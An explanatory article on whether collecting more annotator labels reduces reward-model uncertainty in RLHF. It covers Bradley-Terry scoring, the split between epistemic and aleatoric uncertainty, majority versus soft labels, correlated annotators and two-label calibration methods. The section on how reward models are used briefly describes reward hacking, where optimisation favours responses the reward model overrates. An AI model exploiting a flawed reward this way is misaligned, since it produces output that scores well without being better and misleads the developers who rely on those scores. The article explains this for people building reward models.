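# Does collecting more annotators reduce reward-model uncertainty, and for which disputed items?

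## Reward models, preference labels and two kinds of uncertainty

A reward model is a machine-learning model that scores a language model's responses, giving higher scores to those that people are more likely to prefer. Developers fit it to human judgements and then use its scores to train the language model, a procedure usually called reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). People often disagree about which of two answers is better, and developers can pay for more opinions when they do. The extra opinions might supply information that the reward model lacks, or they might only measure more precisely how people divide, and in some cases they do neither. The result depends on the kind of uncertainty involved, and this literature uses the word "uncertainty" in several senses.

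### From a comparison to a score

The unit of data is a comparison between two candidate responses, A and B, to the same prompt. An annotator picks the better response, and that judgement is a label. In *Lecture 2* of his online course on RLHF, Lambert gives the example of a request to explain in one sentence why the sky is blue. One response names Rayleigh scattering and explains which wavelengths scatter most, while the other says little more than that it is all physics. Few annotators would hesitate to pick the first. *Lecture 8* has a harder pair, two short poems about an optimistic goldfish, each by a different commercial model. Neither poem is correct or incorrect, and a hundred readers would probably not all choose the same one.

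Some annotation screens record only which response an annotator prefers, while others also record how strongly. Lambert describes a five-point scale with a tie in the middle, and an eight-point scale, used by Anthropic for early versions of its Claude models, with no middle, so annotators must favor one response. Almost everyone then discards the grades and keeps only which response won. A strong preference and a near-tie then look the same in the data, so some apparent disagreement may come from annotators who found the two responses about equal but had to choose. Meta kept the strength of preference when it trained Llama 2, as an extra margin in the training loss, but Lambert reports that it dropped the term for Llama 3 after seeing diminishing improvements.

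The reward model itself is usually a language model with an added output layer that returns a single number r for a prompt and a response. Something has to connect that number to the labels, and the standard choice is the Bradley-Terry model, which two statisticians published in 1952:

P(A preferred to B) = σ(r(A) − r(B)), where σ(z) = 1 / (1 + e^(−z))

If the model scores A at 2.1 and B at 1.0, the difference is 1.1, and the predicted probability that an annotator chooses A is 1/(1 + e^(−1.1)), or about 0.75. The model therefore predicts that three in four annotators would choose A. A difference of zero gives 0.5, and a difference of about 2.94 gives 0.95. Scores of 102.1 and 101.0 would also give 0.75, because only the difference matters. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026), a mathematical treatment of deep learning, states the general proposition that shifting the scores by any amount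 that depends only on the prompt leaves every preference probability unchanged.

Training adjusts the model's parameters to minimise the average log loss over the dataset. The loss for one label is −log σ(r(chosen) − r(rejected)). With the scores above and natural logarithms, it is 0.29 if the annotator chose A and 1.39 if the annotator chose B. The method is ordinary logistic regression on reward differences, with a neural network computing the rewards.

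Developers use the finished reward model in several ways. In best-of-N sampling, the language model writes N responses and the user receives the one with the highest score. Rejection sampling fine-tunes the language model on the top-scoring responses. Reinforcement learning changes the language model to raise its expected reward, minus a penalty for drifting too far from where it started. Because all of these procedures select for high scores, they also select for responses that the reward model overrates. Researchers call this reward hacking. Reward hacking and the cost of labels are the main reasons researchers want to know which scores they can trust.

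### Ignorance and division

Let the vote share p be the proportion of a stated population that would prefer A. A reward model may predict 0.5 either because the population is evenly divided or because the model has seen too little data to estimate p, which could be almost any value.

Model uncertainty, which the wider literature calls epistemic, is the reward model's uncertainty due to a lack of data. Label ambiguity, or aleatoric uncertainty, is the spread of labels that remains even when the vote share is known exactly. Hüllermeier and Waegeman (2019), in *Aleatoric and Epistemic Uncertainty in Machine Learning*, illustrate the difference with a coin and a Swahili word. Nobody can say whether a fair coin will land heads or tails, and someone who knows no Swahili can't say whether "kichwa" means head or tail, but a dictionary would resolve the second question. They also borrow the example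 of a weather forecaster who is quite sure that the chance of rain is 50%. A reward model could be in the same position with the goldfish poems. If readers split evenly and the model predicts 0.5, more labels would not improve its prediction for that comparison, although the next label would still be a coin toss.

Label ambiguity, which textbooks often describe as irreducible, is irreducible only while the question stays the same. Hüllermeier and Waegeman give an example in which two overlapping classes of data points separate cleanly once a second feature is measured for each point, and *JUCAL* (2026), a paper on calibrating both kinds of uncertainty, acknowledges the same condition. For preference data, the missing feature might be context. If a prompt asks for an explanation of inflation, annotators may disagree because they imagine different readers. Adding "for a ten-year-old" to the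 prompt may bring most of them into agreement, but collecting more labels on the original prompt would not.

### Splitting the total

Entropy puts numbers on the distinction. The entropy of a two-way choice with probability p is

H(p) = −p log₂ p − (1 − p) log₂(1 − p)

It equals 1 bit at p = 0.5 and falls to zero when p is 0 or 1. Now take a collection of plausible models, all compatible with the data so far, each with its own prediction p for the same comparison. Write E for the average over these models. Then

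H(E[p]) = E[H(p)] + remainder

The left side is total uncertainty, the entropy of the averaged prediction. The first term on the right is the average entropy of the individual models' predictions, and it estimates label ambiguity. The remainder measures how much the plausible models disagree, and it estimates model uncertainty. *Bayesian Active Learning for Classification and Preference Learning* (Houlsby, Huszár and colleagues, 2011) proposed labelling the items with the largest remainder, and showed that the remainder equals the information one new label is expected to give about the model's parameters.

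In practice, the plausible models are usually an ensemble of reward models that developers train with different random seeds or on different samples of the data. Two ensembles can both predict 0.5 on average for the same comparison.

| Ensemble | Members' predictions | Total, H(E[p]) | Average entropy, E[H(p)] | Remainder |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unanimous | all 0.5 | 1.00 bit | 1.00 bit | 0 |
| Split | half 0.95, half 0.05 | 1.00 bit | 0.29 bits | 0.71 bits |

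The two ensembles have the same averaged prediction, but only the split one shows a lack of knowledge, because its members are all confident and half of them must be badly wrong. If one new label favors A, Bayes' rule raises the combined weight of the members that predicted 0.95 from 0.5 to 0.95, and the split ensemble's averaged prediction moves from 0.5 to about 0.9. The same label doesn't change the unanimous ensemble's prediction, because each member gave that outcome the same probability.

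The ensemble's unanimity does not show that it has learned anything. *Active learning for reducing labeling effort in text classification tasks* (2021) treats a set of identical 0.5 predictions as a sign that the model is very confident, which seems too quick. Members that had learned nothing and gave every response the same score would also all predict 0.5. Members built on one pretrained language model may share its blind spots. Bickford Smith and colleagues (2024), in *Rethinking Aleatoric and Epistemic Uncertainty*, make the general point more formally. People usually want to know how far predictive uncertainty would fall with unlimited further data. The remainder only estimates that quantity, and the estimate can be highly inaccurate. The paper suggests reading the remainder as an approximate measure of what the next label would reveal about the parameters.

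Reward models in an ensemble can also give very different scores while implying the same preference. Suppose one member scores A and B at 2.1 and 1.0, and another scores them at 7.1 and 6.0. Both put A ahead by 1.1, but the standard deviation of A's reward across the pair is about 3.5. That figure reflects an arbitrary constant in the scores, so it would mislead a developer who used it to measure uncertainty about the preference. *RewardUQ* (2026), a framework from ETH Zurich for comparing uncertainty estimates in reward models, adds a term to the ensemble's training loss that keeps rewards centred near zero.

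### Where the noise sits

The appendix of *RewardUQ* spells out a modelling choice that most papers make without comment. Under the standard Bradley-Terry assumption, each response has one fixed reward, and the difference between two rewards determines the probability that one response is preferred to the other. The label is a single Bernoulli draw with that probability. All the label ambiguity comes from this draw. Because the reward itself is fixed, any doubt about its value is model uncertainty.

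Other models give each response a normal distribution of rewards, with its own mean and variance. To generate a label, they first draw a reward for each response, then make the Bernoulli draw using those rewards. Averaging over the possible rewards moves the predicted vote share towards 0.5. If the mean rewards are 2.1 and 1.0 as before, but each has a standard deviation of 2, the predicted vote share for A falls from 0.75 to about 0.63. *Learning Ordinal Probabilistic Reward from Preferences* (2026) derives Bradley-Terry as a special case of models in which every response has a distribution of scores. *Mitigating Reward Hacking in RLHF via Bayesian Non-negative Reward Modeling* (2026) includes both kinds of uncertainty in the reward, using a random hidden variable to represent label ambiguity and random weights in the final layer to represent model uncertainty.

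Labels on a single comparison are not enough to determine whether the rewards are spread out or fixed. A vote share of 0.63 is equally consistent with two spread-out rewards whose means differ by 1.1 and two fixed rewards that differ by 0.53. A thousand annotators would give a precise estimate of the vote share but would not help distinguish these two descriptions. That would require other evidence, such as comparisons of each response with other responses.

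A large "reward variance" can therefore reflect missing data in one paper and differences between people in another. The literature also uses "uncertainty" in other senses. *RewardUQ* notes that some researchers treat a small gap between two rewards as uncertainty, a measure that would be zero for both ensembles in the table. *Uncertainty Quantification for Large Language Model Reward Learning under Heterogeneous Human Feedback* (Liu, Lu and Sun, 2025) uses the term for the statistical error of the fitted reward when annotators differ in how consistently they choose. More labels should reduce both that error and ensemble disagreement, but they should not change a correctly estimated spread of rewards. They may even make a small gap smaller if they show that people really are divided.

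Hüllermeier and Waegeman use "model uncertainty" more narrowly, for uncertainty about whether the chosen type of model can represent the truth at all. They call the uncertainty that comes from limited data "approximation uncertainty". The difference matters when human preferences are intransitive, which Lambert points out can happen. If most people prefer A to B, B to C and C to A, giving each item a single score cannot reproduce all three preferences, because r(A) would have to exceed itself. An ensemble of Bradley-Terry models could agree closely on such a case and all be wrong, however many labels they had.

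### What "more annotators" can mean

The phrase "more annotators" is also ambiguous. A hypothetical project in which 50 people label 10,000 comparisons once each could be expanded or rearranged in three ways.

| Plan | Comparisons | Labels per comparison | People | Labels in total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 10,000 | 1 | 50 | 10,000 |
| More labels per comparison | 2,500 | 4 | 50 | 10,000 |
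| More people in the pool | 10,000 | 1 | 1,000 | 10,000 |
| More labels in total | 40,000 | 1 | 50 | 40,000 |

Collecting four labels per comparison gives direct evidence of how annotators divide on each item, but a fixed budget then covers only a quarter as many items. Expanding the pool from 50 annotators to 1,000, with one label per comparison, still gives only one opinion on each item. It does change whose vote share the labels estimate, which matters a good deal if the original 50 were alike in age, country or training. Spending four times as much on new comparisons should reduce model uncertainty on prompts and responses that the original data missed. Each item still has only one label, but a reward model can pick up disagreement indirectly when similar comparisons carry opposite labels.

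Once a comparison has several labels, the developer has to decide what to train on. Say three of four annotators choose A. The majority label keeps the winner, A, and drops the dissent. The soft label keeps the observed proportion, 0.75, as the training target. The loss for a soft label q is

−q log σ(d) − (1 − q) log(1 − σ(d))

where d is the reward difference r(A) − r(B). It reaches its minimum when σ(d) equals q, which for q = 0.75 means a difference of about 1.1. A majority label amounts to setting q = 1. The loss then keeps falling as the difference grows, and only the other comparisons in the dataset, or limits on training, hold it in check. Majority labels thus push the model towards certainty on exactly the items where people were divided.

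Soft labels also discard the number of annotators. Three votes out of four and 75 out of 100 both become 0.75, although the larger sample is far better evidence. Vasilakes, Zerva and Ananiadou (2025) address this in *Subjective Logic Encodings* by storing uncertainty about the proportions as a separate quantity. If each annotator's judgement carries an uncertainty of one half, their rule for combining opinions gives two annotators who pick opposite responses an even split with an uncertainty of one third. Ten annotators who divide five to five produce the same even split, but with a lower uncertainty of one eleventh.

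Some dissenting labels are mistakes. An annotation error is a label that the annotator would withdraw after checking, such as one caused by misreading the prompt or clicking the wrong side of the scale. A vote for the less popular goldfish poem is not an error, because the person who cast it would stand by it. Vasilakes and colleagues similarly separate an annotator's reliability and confidence, which they treat as features of the measurement, from the disagreement that persists among reliable and confident people. Errors and real disagreement can produce the same vote count. A 75 to 25 split could mean that a quarter of the population prefers B, or that everyone prefers A and a quarter of the labels are errors. With more labels from the same process, the split would settle at 75 to 25 in either case.

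## One disputed comparison with one, four and a hundred annotators

Suppose a prompt asks why prices rise. Response A is a hundred words longer than response B and gets one more fact right. In the population the developer cares about, 75% would choose A, but the developer has to estimate this share from votes. The first annotator picks A, the first four split 3–1 in its favor, and the first hundred split 75–25. Assume for now that the annotators are a random sample of the population and that none makes a mistake.

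### Estimating the vote share

Sheng, Provost and Ipeirotis (2008), in *Get Another Label?*, studied repeated labelling by error-prone annotators. They start from a uniform prior, which treats every value between 0 and 1 as equally likely before any votes. After *a* votes for A and *b* votes for B, Bayes' rule turns the prior into a Beta distribution with parameters *a* + 1 and *b* + 1. Its mean is (*a* + 1)/(*a* + *b* + 2), and its variance is mean × (1 − mean)/(*a* + *b* + 3). Their setting has one true answer per item, but the same arithmetic works for a vote share.

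The last two columns below split the uncertainty about the next label into average entropy and the remainder, as before, but the average is now over possible vote shares instead of ensemble members.

| Votes, A–B | Estimated vote share | Standard deviation | Chance that most people prefer A | Average entropy | Remainder |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| none | 0.50 | 0.29 | 0.50 | 0.72 bits | 0.28 bits |
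| 1–0 | 0.67 | 0.24 | 0.75 | 0.72 bits | 0.20 bits |
| 3–1 | 0.67 | 0.18 | 0.81 | 0.81 bits | 0.11 bits |
| 75–25 | 0.75 | 0.04 | above 0.999 | 0.81 bits | 0.007 bits |

A single vote and a 3–1 split give the same estimate, 0.67, but the 3–1 split supports it more firmly. After four votes, the central 95% of the distribution still runs from 0.28 to 0.95, so B could be the more popular response. After a hundred votes, it runs from about 0.66 to 0.82.

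Asking more annotators almost eliminates the remainder but not the label ambiguity. A population that splits 75/25 has an entropy of 0.81 bits no matter how many of its members the developer asks. The estimate of label ambiguity rises in the table because the uniform prior gave a lot of weight to nearly unanimous populations.

Four votes also do not reliably distinguish a clear majority from a true tie. A 2–2 split has probability 0.26 when the true vote share is 0.7 and 0.38 when it is 0.5. A developer who initially thought these two shares equally likely would put the chance of a true tie at only 59% after a 2–2 split. After a 50–50 split among a hundred annotators, the odds would be about 6,000 to 1 in favor of a true tie.

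Sheng and colleagues warn against using how split the votes are as a measure of uncertainty. If each annotator has a 0.6 chance of being right, three identical votes still leave a 23% chance that the answer is wrong, while a vote of 600 to 400 leaves almost no doubt about which answer is right.

### Taking the majority

Most datasets keep only the winner of the vote. If each of three annotators is independently right with probability 0.7, all three are right with probability 0.343 and exactly two with probability 0.441, so the majority is right 78% of the time. Sheng and colleagues give the general formula, which produces these values:

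| One annotator | Majority of 3 | Majority of 5 | Majority of 11 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| 0.60 | 0.65 | 0.68 | 0.75 |
| 0.70 | 0.78 | 0.84 | 0.92 |
| 0.90 | 0.97 | 0.99 | above 0.99 |

Extra votes help most when annotators are moderately reliable. They reduce accuracy when annotators are right less than half the time. If each of three annotators is right 40% of the time, their majority is right only 35% of the time. Extra votes can also reduce accuracy when annotators differ in skill. If three annotators are right 50%, 70% and 90% of the time, their majority is right 80% of the time, so the developer would do better to use the best annotator alone.

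All this assumes that the comparison has a correct answer. If it doesn't, the table still gives the chance that the majority label matches the more popular response, but a high chance can make the reward model overstate how much people agree. Suppose a dataset has many comparisons like A and B, each with a vote share of 0.75. With one label each, responses like A win 75% of the time, and a Bradley-Terry reward model should learn a reward gap of about 1.1. With the majority of three annotators, they win 84% of the time and the gap grows to 1.7. With the majority of five, it reaches 2.2, so the developer has paid five times as much for labels that exaggerate the agreement in an unchanged population.

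If the population divides evenly, the majority label is a coin toss, whether it comes from three annotators or ninety-nine.

### From one comparison to the reward model

A reward model has one set of parameters for all comparisons, not a separate vote share for each, and every label constrains those parameters a little. In a simple version, the reward is a weighted sum of two features, length in hundreds of words and number of correct facts. Let x be the difference in features between two responses. For A and B, x = (1, 1), because A is 100 words longer and has one more correct fact.

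Shen, Sun and Ton (2025), in *Reviving The Classics*, give the standard formula for how much a set of comparisons can teach such a model. With m labels on each comparison, the Fisher information matrix is

I = Σ m · p(1 − p) · x xᵀ

where the sum runs over comparisons and x xᵀ is the matrix of products of the entries of x. When labels are plentiful, the inverse of I approximates the covariance matrix of the estimated weights, so more information means smaller errors. Shen and colleagues apply the formula to the last layer of a neural reward model, where the features are numbers that the network computes and they have no convenient names.

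Every label on A and B adds the same matrix, 0.1875 times a two-by-two block of ones, so repeating the comparison makes the entries larger but never adds a new direction. The votes therefore determine only the sum of the two weights, which is about 1.1. Weights of 0 for length and 1.1 for correctness predict a vote share of 0.75, but so do weights of 1.1 and 0, or 3.1 and −2. The last pair would describe people who strongly prefer length and dislike correct facts.

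Now add a comparison between two responses of equal length, one of which has an extra correct fact, so that x = (0, 1). Suppose that people in fact care only about correctness, which makes the vote share 0.75 here as well. The formula then gives these standard deviations:

| Labels | Reward gap between A and B | Length weight | Correctness weight |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 on A and B | 1.15 | undetermined | undetermined |
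| 100 on A and B | 0.23 | undetermined | undetermined |
| 50 on A and B, 50 on the equal-length pair | 0.33 | 0.46 | 0.33 |

Moving half the labels to the new pair makes the estimate for the original dispute somewhat less precise, but it makes it possible to estimate both weights. A hundred labels on A and B give no information about how people would judge a response that is a hundred words longer than its rival but has one fewer correct fact. Dividing the labels between the two comparisons lets the model predict the reward gap for that pair, although with a standard deviation of 0.73.

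"Undetermined" is too strong for a real reward model, because pretraining, other comparisons and limits on the size of the weights all supply some starting guess. But the repeated labels change that guess only in the direction of the comparison they label.

### Even splits and opposed groups

The factor p(1 − p) is largest, at 0.25, when p = 0.5, and falls to 0.0475 when p = 0.95. Each label therefore gives about five times as much information about the reward gap when people divide evenly as when they divide 95 to 5, even though an even split makes the label as unpredictable as a coin toss.

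This difference comes from the shape of the logistic curve. Raising the reward gap by 0.1 moves the vote share from 0.50 to 0.525 in the even case, but only from 0.95 to about 0.955 in the lopsided one. Votes are noisier in the even case, but not enough to cancel the larger shift. Shen and colleagues compare a lopsided pair to a chess game between a world champion and a beginner, from which one learns little about either player's strength. *Towards Optimality in Active Preference Learning* (Zhao and Jun, 2026) also treats near-ties as the informative comparisons.

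This is consistent with the unanimous ensemble described earlier, which gained nothing from another label on an item with p = 0.5, because the benefit of a label also depends on how uncertain the model still is about the reward gap. If only A and B are compared, the fifth label cuts the variance of the estimated gap by a fifth, and the 101st cuts it by about 1%. An evenly split comparison is the most informative only among comparisons whose reward gaps are equally uncertain.

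Uncertainty also depends on the quantity being estimated. With a hundred labels, the standard error of the vote share is 0.05 for an even split and 0.02 for a 95–5 split. The standard error of the reward gap is 0.20 for the even split and 0.46 for the 95–5 split, which reverses the order. A developer who wants to know how people divide on an item would therefore rank the two items' uncertainty differently from one who wants accurate reward weights.

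Zhao and Jun instead aim to identify the correct winner of each pair, so the width of the confidence interval for the reward gap matters less than whether it includes zero. Even a wide interval is enough to identify the winner if it lies entirely above zero. At a reward gap of 1.1, about 18 labels bring the standard error down to half the gap. At a gap of 0.1, where the vote share is 0.525, this takes about 1,600 labels on that comparison. Their analysis assumes that no pair is exactly tied, because labelling would continue indefinitely on a tied pair.

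The case for labelling even splits depends on the Bradley-Terry model being true, which it can be even when people disagree. *Rethinking Bradley-Terry Models in Preference-Based Reward Modeling* (2024) describes annotators who always make the same choice between the same two responses, and who each add a personal bias to the common value of every response. If those biases are independent across responses and follow a Gumbel distribution, a bell-like curve with a longer right tail, the population's vote shares obey Bradley-Terry exactly. The model can fail when an annotator's biases are correlated across responses, so that someone who favors one long answer favors them all.

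Suppose 60% of people give each extra hundred words a reward of 2, and the other 40% give it −2. When two answers differ by a hundred words, 58% choose the longer one. A Bradley-Terry model fitted to these choices gives everyone the same weak preference for length, a reward of 0.31 per hundred words. At a difference of three hundred words, it predicts that 72% will choose the longer answer. The true figure is 60%, and it can't go higher because the other 40% prefer shorter answers. More labels on the first pair would make the estimate of 0.31 more precise, but nobody in this population has that preference.

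The information formula also overstates the value of each label here. It assigns each one 0.24 units because the overall vote is nearly tied. Within either group, however, the split is 88 to 12, so a label is worth only 0.11 units, and only to a developer who knows the annotator's group. Much of the apparent noise in the votes comes from which group each annotator happened to belong to.

Dumoulin, Johnson and colleagues (2023), in *A density estimation perspective on learning from pairwise human preferences*, simulated a population of this kind with two coffee drinkers, one who likes it iced and one who likes it hot. The dataset records which of two temperatures won but not who chose. In large regions of the data, vote shares are near 0.5 because the two drinkers have strong and opposite preferences. A model fitted on the assumption of a single annotator selects lukewarm coffee, which neither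 person enjoys. The simulation used 32,768 comparisons, so a shortage of labels was not the main problem.

The same thing happened with text. Dumoulin and colleagues used two language models as synthetic annotators, one trained on short sentences and the other on long ones, and chose between them at random for each comparison. The model trained on the mixed labels wrote medium-length sentences much more often than either annotator did. When a single synthetic annotator favoured both short and long sentences, the trained model produced both. The team separated the two coffee drinkers without knowing who had cast which vote, but the same method failed on the sentences. *From RLHF to Direct Alignment* (2026) reports a proof that pairwise choices alone cannot, in general, identify hidden types of annotator, and *What Does Disagreement Mean?* (2026) argues that no better estimator would fix this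 with anonymous two-way labels.

### Annotators who err together

So far every annotator has counted as an independent draw. Sheng and colleagues expected real annotators to have correlated errors, and even a small correlation changes the arithmetic a great deal. Let m annotators each choose A with probability p, and let ρ be the correlation between any two of their votes. The variance of the observed vote share adds up m variances of p(1 − p) and m(m − 1) covariances of ρp(1 − p), all divided by m². As *Diversity Combining for Multi-Path LLM Reasoning* (2026) sets out, this comes to

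p(1 − p) · (1 + (m − 1)ρ) / m

which is the variance that a smaller number of independent annotators would give:

effective number = m / (1 + (m − 1)ρ)

With ρ = 0.1, four annotators count as about 3 independent annotators, a hundred count as about 9, and a thousand count as 9.9. The limit is 1/ρ, or 10. This correlation raises the standard error of the 75–25 vote in the example from 0.04 to 0.14.

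If the developer picks annotators at random and they answer independently, their votes on a given comparison are uncorrelated, however divided they are. A correlation of 0.1 means that something shifts the whole batch's votes in the same direction, perhaps the instructions or the firm that recruited the annotators. At p = 0.75, this correlation corresponds to a shift with a standard deviation of 14 percentage points. A hundred annotators measure the opinion of their own batch quite well, but that opinion may be 14 points away from the population's.

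Raw agreement between annotators can overstate ρ. Two careful annotators will agree on most of a dataset because A is plainly better in some comparisons and B in others, and that agreement is no evidence of a shared tilt. *Quantifying and Correcting Measurement Error in LLM-Generated Classifications* (2025) therefore computes the correlation separately for each true answer, since pooling the items would inflate it for an accurate judge.

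The best measurements here come from language models used as judges. In *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, Kohli (2026) had nine models from seven families decide whether one sentence follows from another, on items that each had a hundred human labels. On the main dataset, the judges' errors had an average correlation of 0.39. At that correlation, nine judges are equivalent to 2.2 independent ones, and adding more judges can't raise that number above 2.6. Independent judges would have reached about 94% accuracy, after allowing for differences in item difficulty, but the actual panel reached 72%. When all nine agreed, they were wrong 9% of the time. On a set of preference comparisons, the nine were equivalent to 2.0 independent judges.

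Human annotators probably do better, but Kohli's estimate that ten human labels are equivalent to 4.0 to 5.8 independent ones is weak evidence either way. He drew ten labels for each item independently from its pooled human votes, so any correlation in the sample must come from differences between items. A bias shared by all the annotators would not show up as correlation.

One person's labels on different items can also be correlated. *Two Emojis of Difference* (2026) analyses a benchmark of emotional text in which three people judged 290 items. The annotator's identity accounted for 29% of the variance from random factors. One system ranked third with all three annotators included, first when one was left out and last when another was. With only three annotators, adding items could never have achieved the usual standard of reliability, but having 27 annotators judge the same items would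 have. Pairwise comparisons avoid part of this problem, because an annotator who rates everything generously favours neither response, but an annotator's preference for long answers would still affect their choices.

A bias that the entire pool shares is worse than a correlation that varies from batch to batch, because recruiting more batches from the same pool doesn't dilute it. In *How Many Humans Are 32 LLM Judges Worth?*, Li, Yu and Li (2026) split the error into variance, which falls with more judges until only the shared variation is left, and the square of the average displacement, which stays the same however many judges share that displacement. Their 32 models recovered the spread of human labels about as well as 2 to 4 independently drawn human labels per item. Extrapolating to an unlimited number of similar judges barely changed the figure, to between 2.4 and 4.0.

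Suppose the 75% in the example was true only of the annotator pool, whose members all learned from the same guidelines to reward detail, and that 60% of the intended users would choose A. The vote share among four independent annotators from the pool would typically differ from the users' 60% by about 26 points. With a hundred annotators the difference would be about 16 points, and with ten thousand about 15. The standard error computed from the ten thousand votes would be less than half a point. The developer could not detect the gap between annotators and users from those votes and would have to ask some of the users.

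## What a second label on the same item reveals

The hundred votes in the example above were all on one comparison. Suppose instead that a reward model predicts 0.5 for each of a thousand comparisons, each with a single label. Annotators chose A in about 500 of them, so the predictions are calibrated. People may be evenly divided on every comparison. Or nearly everyone may prefer A in half of them and B in the other half, and the model can't tell which half a comparison belongs to. Single labels give the same count in both cases, so labeling another thousand such comparisons once each would not show which is true.

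Ahdritz, Gollakota and colleagues (2024), in *Provable Uncertainty Decomposition via Higher-Order Calibration*, use X-rays as an example. A model gives each of many scans a 50% chance of showing a bone that needs a cast. Either all the scans are ambiguous, or half of them clearly call for a cast and half clearly don't. One doctor's opinion per scan can't distinguish these cases, but two independent opinions per scan can, because the doctors would disagree on about half of the scans in the first case and none in the second.

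### How often two annotators disagree

Let p again be the vote share for A. Two independent annotators disagree if one picks A and the other B, which has probability p(1 − p) in each order, so

P(two labels differ) = 2p(1 − p)

If a share p of annotators prefers one response, two annotators chosen at random disagree with probability 2p(1 − p). This probability is 0.5 for an even split, 0.375 for a 75–25 split, 0.095 for a 95–5 split and zero when everyone agrees. Over a set of comparisons with different vote shares, the expected disagreement rate is the average of 2p(1 − p). Half the observed rate is therefore an unbiased estimate of the average p(1 − p), which is the variance of a single label. Like entropy, this variance can measure label ambiguity.

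The more obvious method, putting each comparison's observed vote share into the formula, underestimates the ambiguity. With one label per comparison, it always returns zero. With two, the observed share can only be 0, 0.5 or 1, and the resulting average is half the true one. With m labels, the average is (m − 1)/m of the true one, so even ten labels per comparison would understate the ambiguity by a tenth.

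Second labels measure how ambiguous a group of comparisons is. If two annotators label each of 1,000 comparisons and disagree on 37.5% of them, the standard error of that rate is about 1.5 percentage points. Two labels give little information about any single comparison, because two annotators agree 62.5% of the time on a comparison that divides people 75 to 25. A developer needs second labels only on a random sample of the group. If the developer collects them only when a comparison looks difficult, the estimate applies only to difficult-looking comparisons.

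The identity also requires the two labels to be independent. Asking the same person twice would mostly measure that person's consistency. If two annotators share a tilt that varies from batch to batch, with the correlation of 0.1 used earlier, they disagree on 33.75% of 75–25 comparisons instead of 37.5%, which makes people look less divided than they are. Taking the two labels from different batches avoids this. Annotation errors usually have the opposite effect. If everyone prefers A but each label has a 10% chance of being wrong, the labels differ in 18% of pairs, which the developer would mistake for label ambiguity.

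### Splitting the Brier score

The disagreement rate becomes more useful when a developer combines it with the Brier score, the average squared difference between the predicted probability and the label, where a vote for A counts as 1 and a vote for B as 0. If the model predicts q and the vote share is p, the expected score is

p(1 − q)² + (1 − p)q² = (q − p)² + p(1 − p)

The term (q − p)² is the squared error against the true vote share, which a better model could reduce. The term p(1 − p) would remain even if the model predicted every vote share exactly. One label per comparison is enough to compute the total, and a second label makes it possible to separate the two terms. For the thousand comparisons with a prediction of 0.5, the two possibilities are as follows, taking "nearly everyone" to mean a 95–5 split.

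| True vote shares | Brier score | Pairs that differ | Average p(1 − p) | Squared error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| all 0.5 | 0.25 | 50% | 0.25 | 0 |
| half 0.95, half 0.05 | 0.25 | 9.5% | 0.0475 | 0.2025 |

Real datasets will mostly fall between these extremes. Suppose a reward model has a Brier score of 0.22 on 2,000 held-out comparisons, and the second annotator disagrees with the first on 30% of them. The average p(1 − p) is then 0.15. Subtracting this from the Brier score leaves a mean squared error of 0.07 between the predictions and the true vote shares, so a typical prediction is off by about 26 percentage points. If training on more data lowers the Brier score to 0.19, the score improves by only about a seventh, but the squared error falls from 0.07 to 0.04. A developer who knew only the Brier scores couldn't calculate either squared error.

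The same subtraction also works one pair at a time. If y₁ and y₂ are the two labels, the product (y₁ − q)(y₂ − q) averages to (q − p)², because the random parts of independent labels cancel out. When q is 0.5, the product is 0.25 if the annotators agree and −0.25 if they differ. A single product can be negative, although a squared error can't, which is another reason to use the method only on groups.

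The squared error includes both model uncertainty, in the sense used so far, and any error that remains after the model has had plenty of data. For example, the Bradley-Terry model fitted earlier to people with opposite preferences about length predicted a vote share of 72% when the true share was 60%. That gap adds 0.0144 to the squared error however many labels the developer collects.

### Teaching a model to predict both labels

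So far the second label has only been used to check a finished model. *Experts Don't Cheat* (Johnson, Tarlow and colleagues, 2024) uses it in training, so that the model also estimates its own error. The model learns to predict two independent answers to the same question, and is given one answer before it predicts the other. As the title suggests, a student who already knows the material gains nothing from copying a neighbor. In the same way, a large change in the model's prediction after it is given the first answer is a sign that it did not know the material.

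For a comparison, the estimate is

V = P(A) × (P(second label is A, given that the first is A) − P(A))

and it requires only two predictions from the model. For the unanimous ensemble described earlier, whose prediction stays at 0.5 after a vote for A, V is zero. For the split ensemble, whose prediction rises to 0.905, V is 0.5 × 0.405 = 0.2025, the same squared error as in the table.

Johnson and colleagues prove that this agreement holds whenever the model's predictions about pairs are calibrated, meaning that among items with the same predicted probabilities for each pair of answers, the pairs occur at the predicted rates. The average V over such a group then equals the model's average squared error against the true vote shares. The proof makes no assumption about how those vote shares depend on the prompt. It also shows that at least 95% of the true vote shares lie within √(V/0.05) of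 the prediction. This interval is wide, since V must be 0.0005 or lower to guarantee a margin of 10 percentage points.

Real models are never perfectly calibrated, so Johnson and colleagues also give a correction for two-way labels. For each pair in a separate set, it divides the product (y₁ − q)(y₂ − q) by the model's own estimate of its squared error. It then averages the results and widens or narrows the intervals based on that average. The adjusted intervals hold for a randomly chosen item with high probability, even if the model is poor. No method can give a comparable guarantee from one label per item without further assumptions. But the paper's illustration, on synthetic data, used a million pairs.

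The main experiment used CIFAR-10H, a set of 10,000 small photographs, each sorted into one of ten categories by more than 50 people. The team first trained its networks on other images with three labels each, then trained them further on half of the CIFAR-10H images and tested them on the other half. For each training image, the pair-predicting networks received two randomly chosen labels together, while the other methods received the same two labels as separate examples. In a harder version, the team added categories that made the labels more random and scrambled the middle of each picture. The table compares each method's estimate of its squared error with its actual squared error against the annotators' votes, summed over categories.

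| Method | Estimated error | Actual error | Estimated, harder version | Actual, harder version |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ensemble of 8 networks | 0.014 | 0.053 | 0.014 | 0.148 |
| Gaussian-process network | 0.005 | 0.052 | 0.033 | 0.145 |
| Ordinary network trained on pairs | 0.052 | 0.068 | 0.134 | 0.154 |
| Gaussian-process network trained on pairs | 0.054 | 0.052 | 0.153 | 0.150 |

The ensemble's error nearly tripled on the harder version, but the spread of its members' predictions didn't change, because they made the same mistakes. The Gaussian-process network normally estimates its uncertainty from how far an input lies from its training data. Training it on pairs didn't change its accuracy, only how well it estimated the size of its errors.

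Johnson and colleagues also trained a small language model on questions such as "Tell me about digit 24 of π", each paired with two randomly chosen true answers, such as the digit itself and the number of letters in its name. Much of the variation in the answers was harmless, but the model had not learned the later digits. Filtering by how much the first answer helped predict the second kept more responses, with fewer false ones, than filtering by the model's own probabilities. Calibration was weaker than on images. The confidence score should never exceed 1, but it reached about 10,000 for a few malformed answers.

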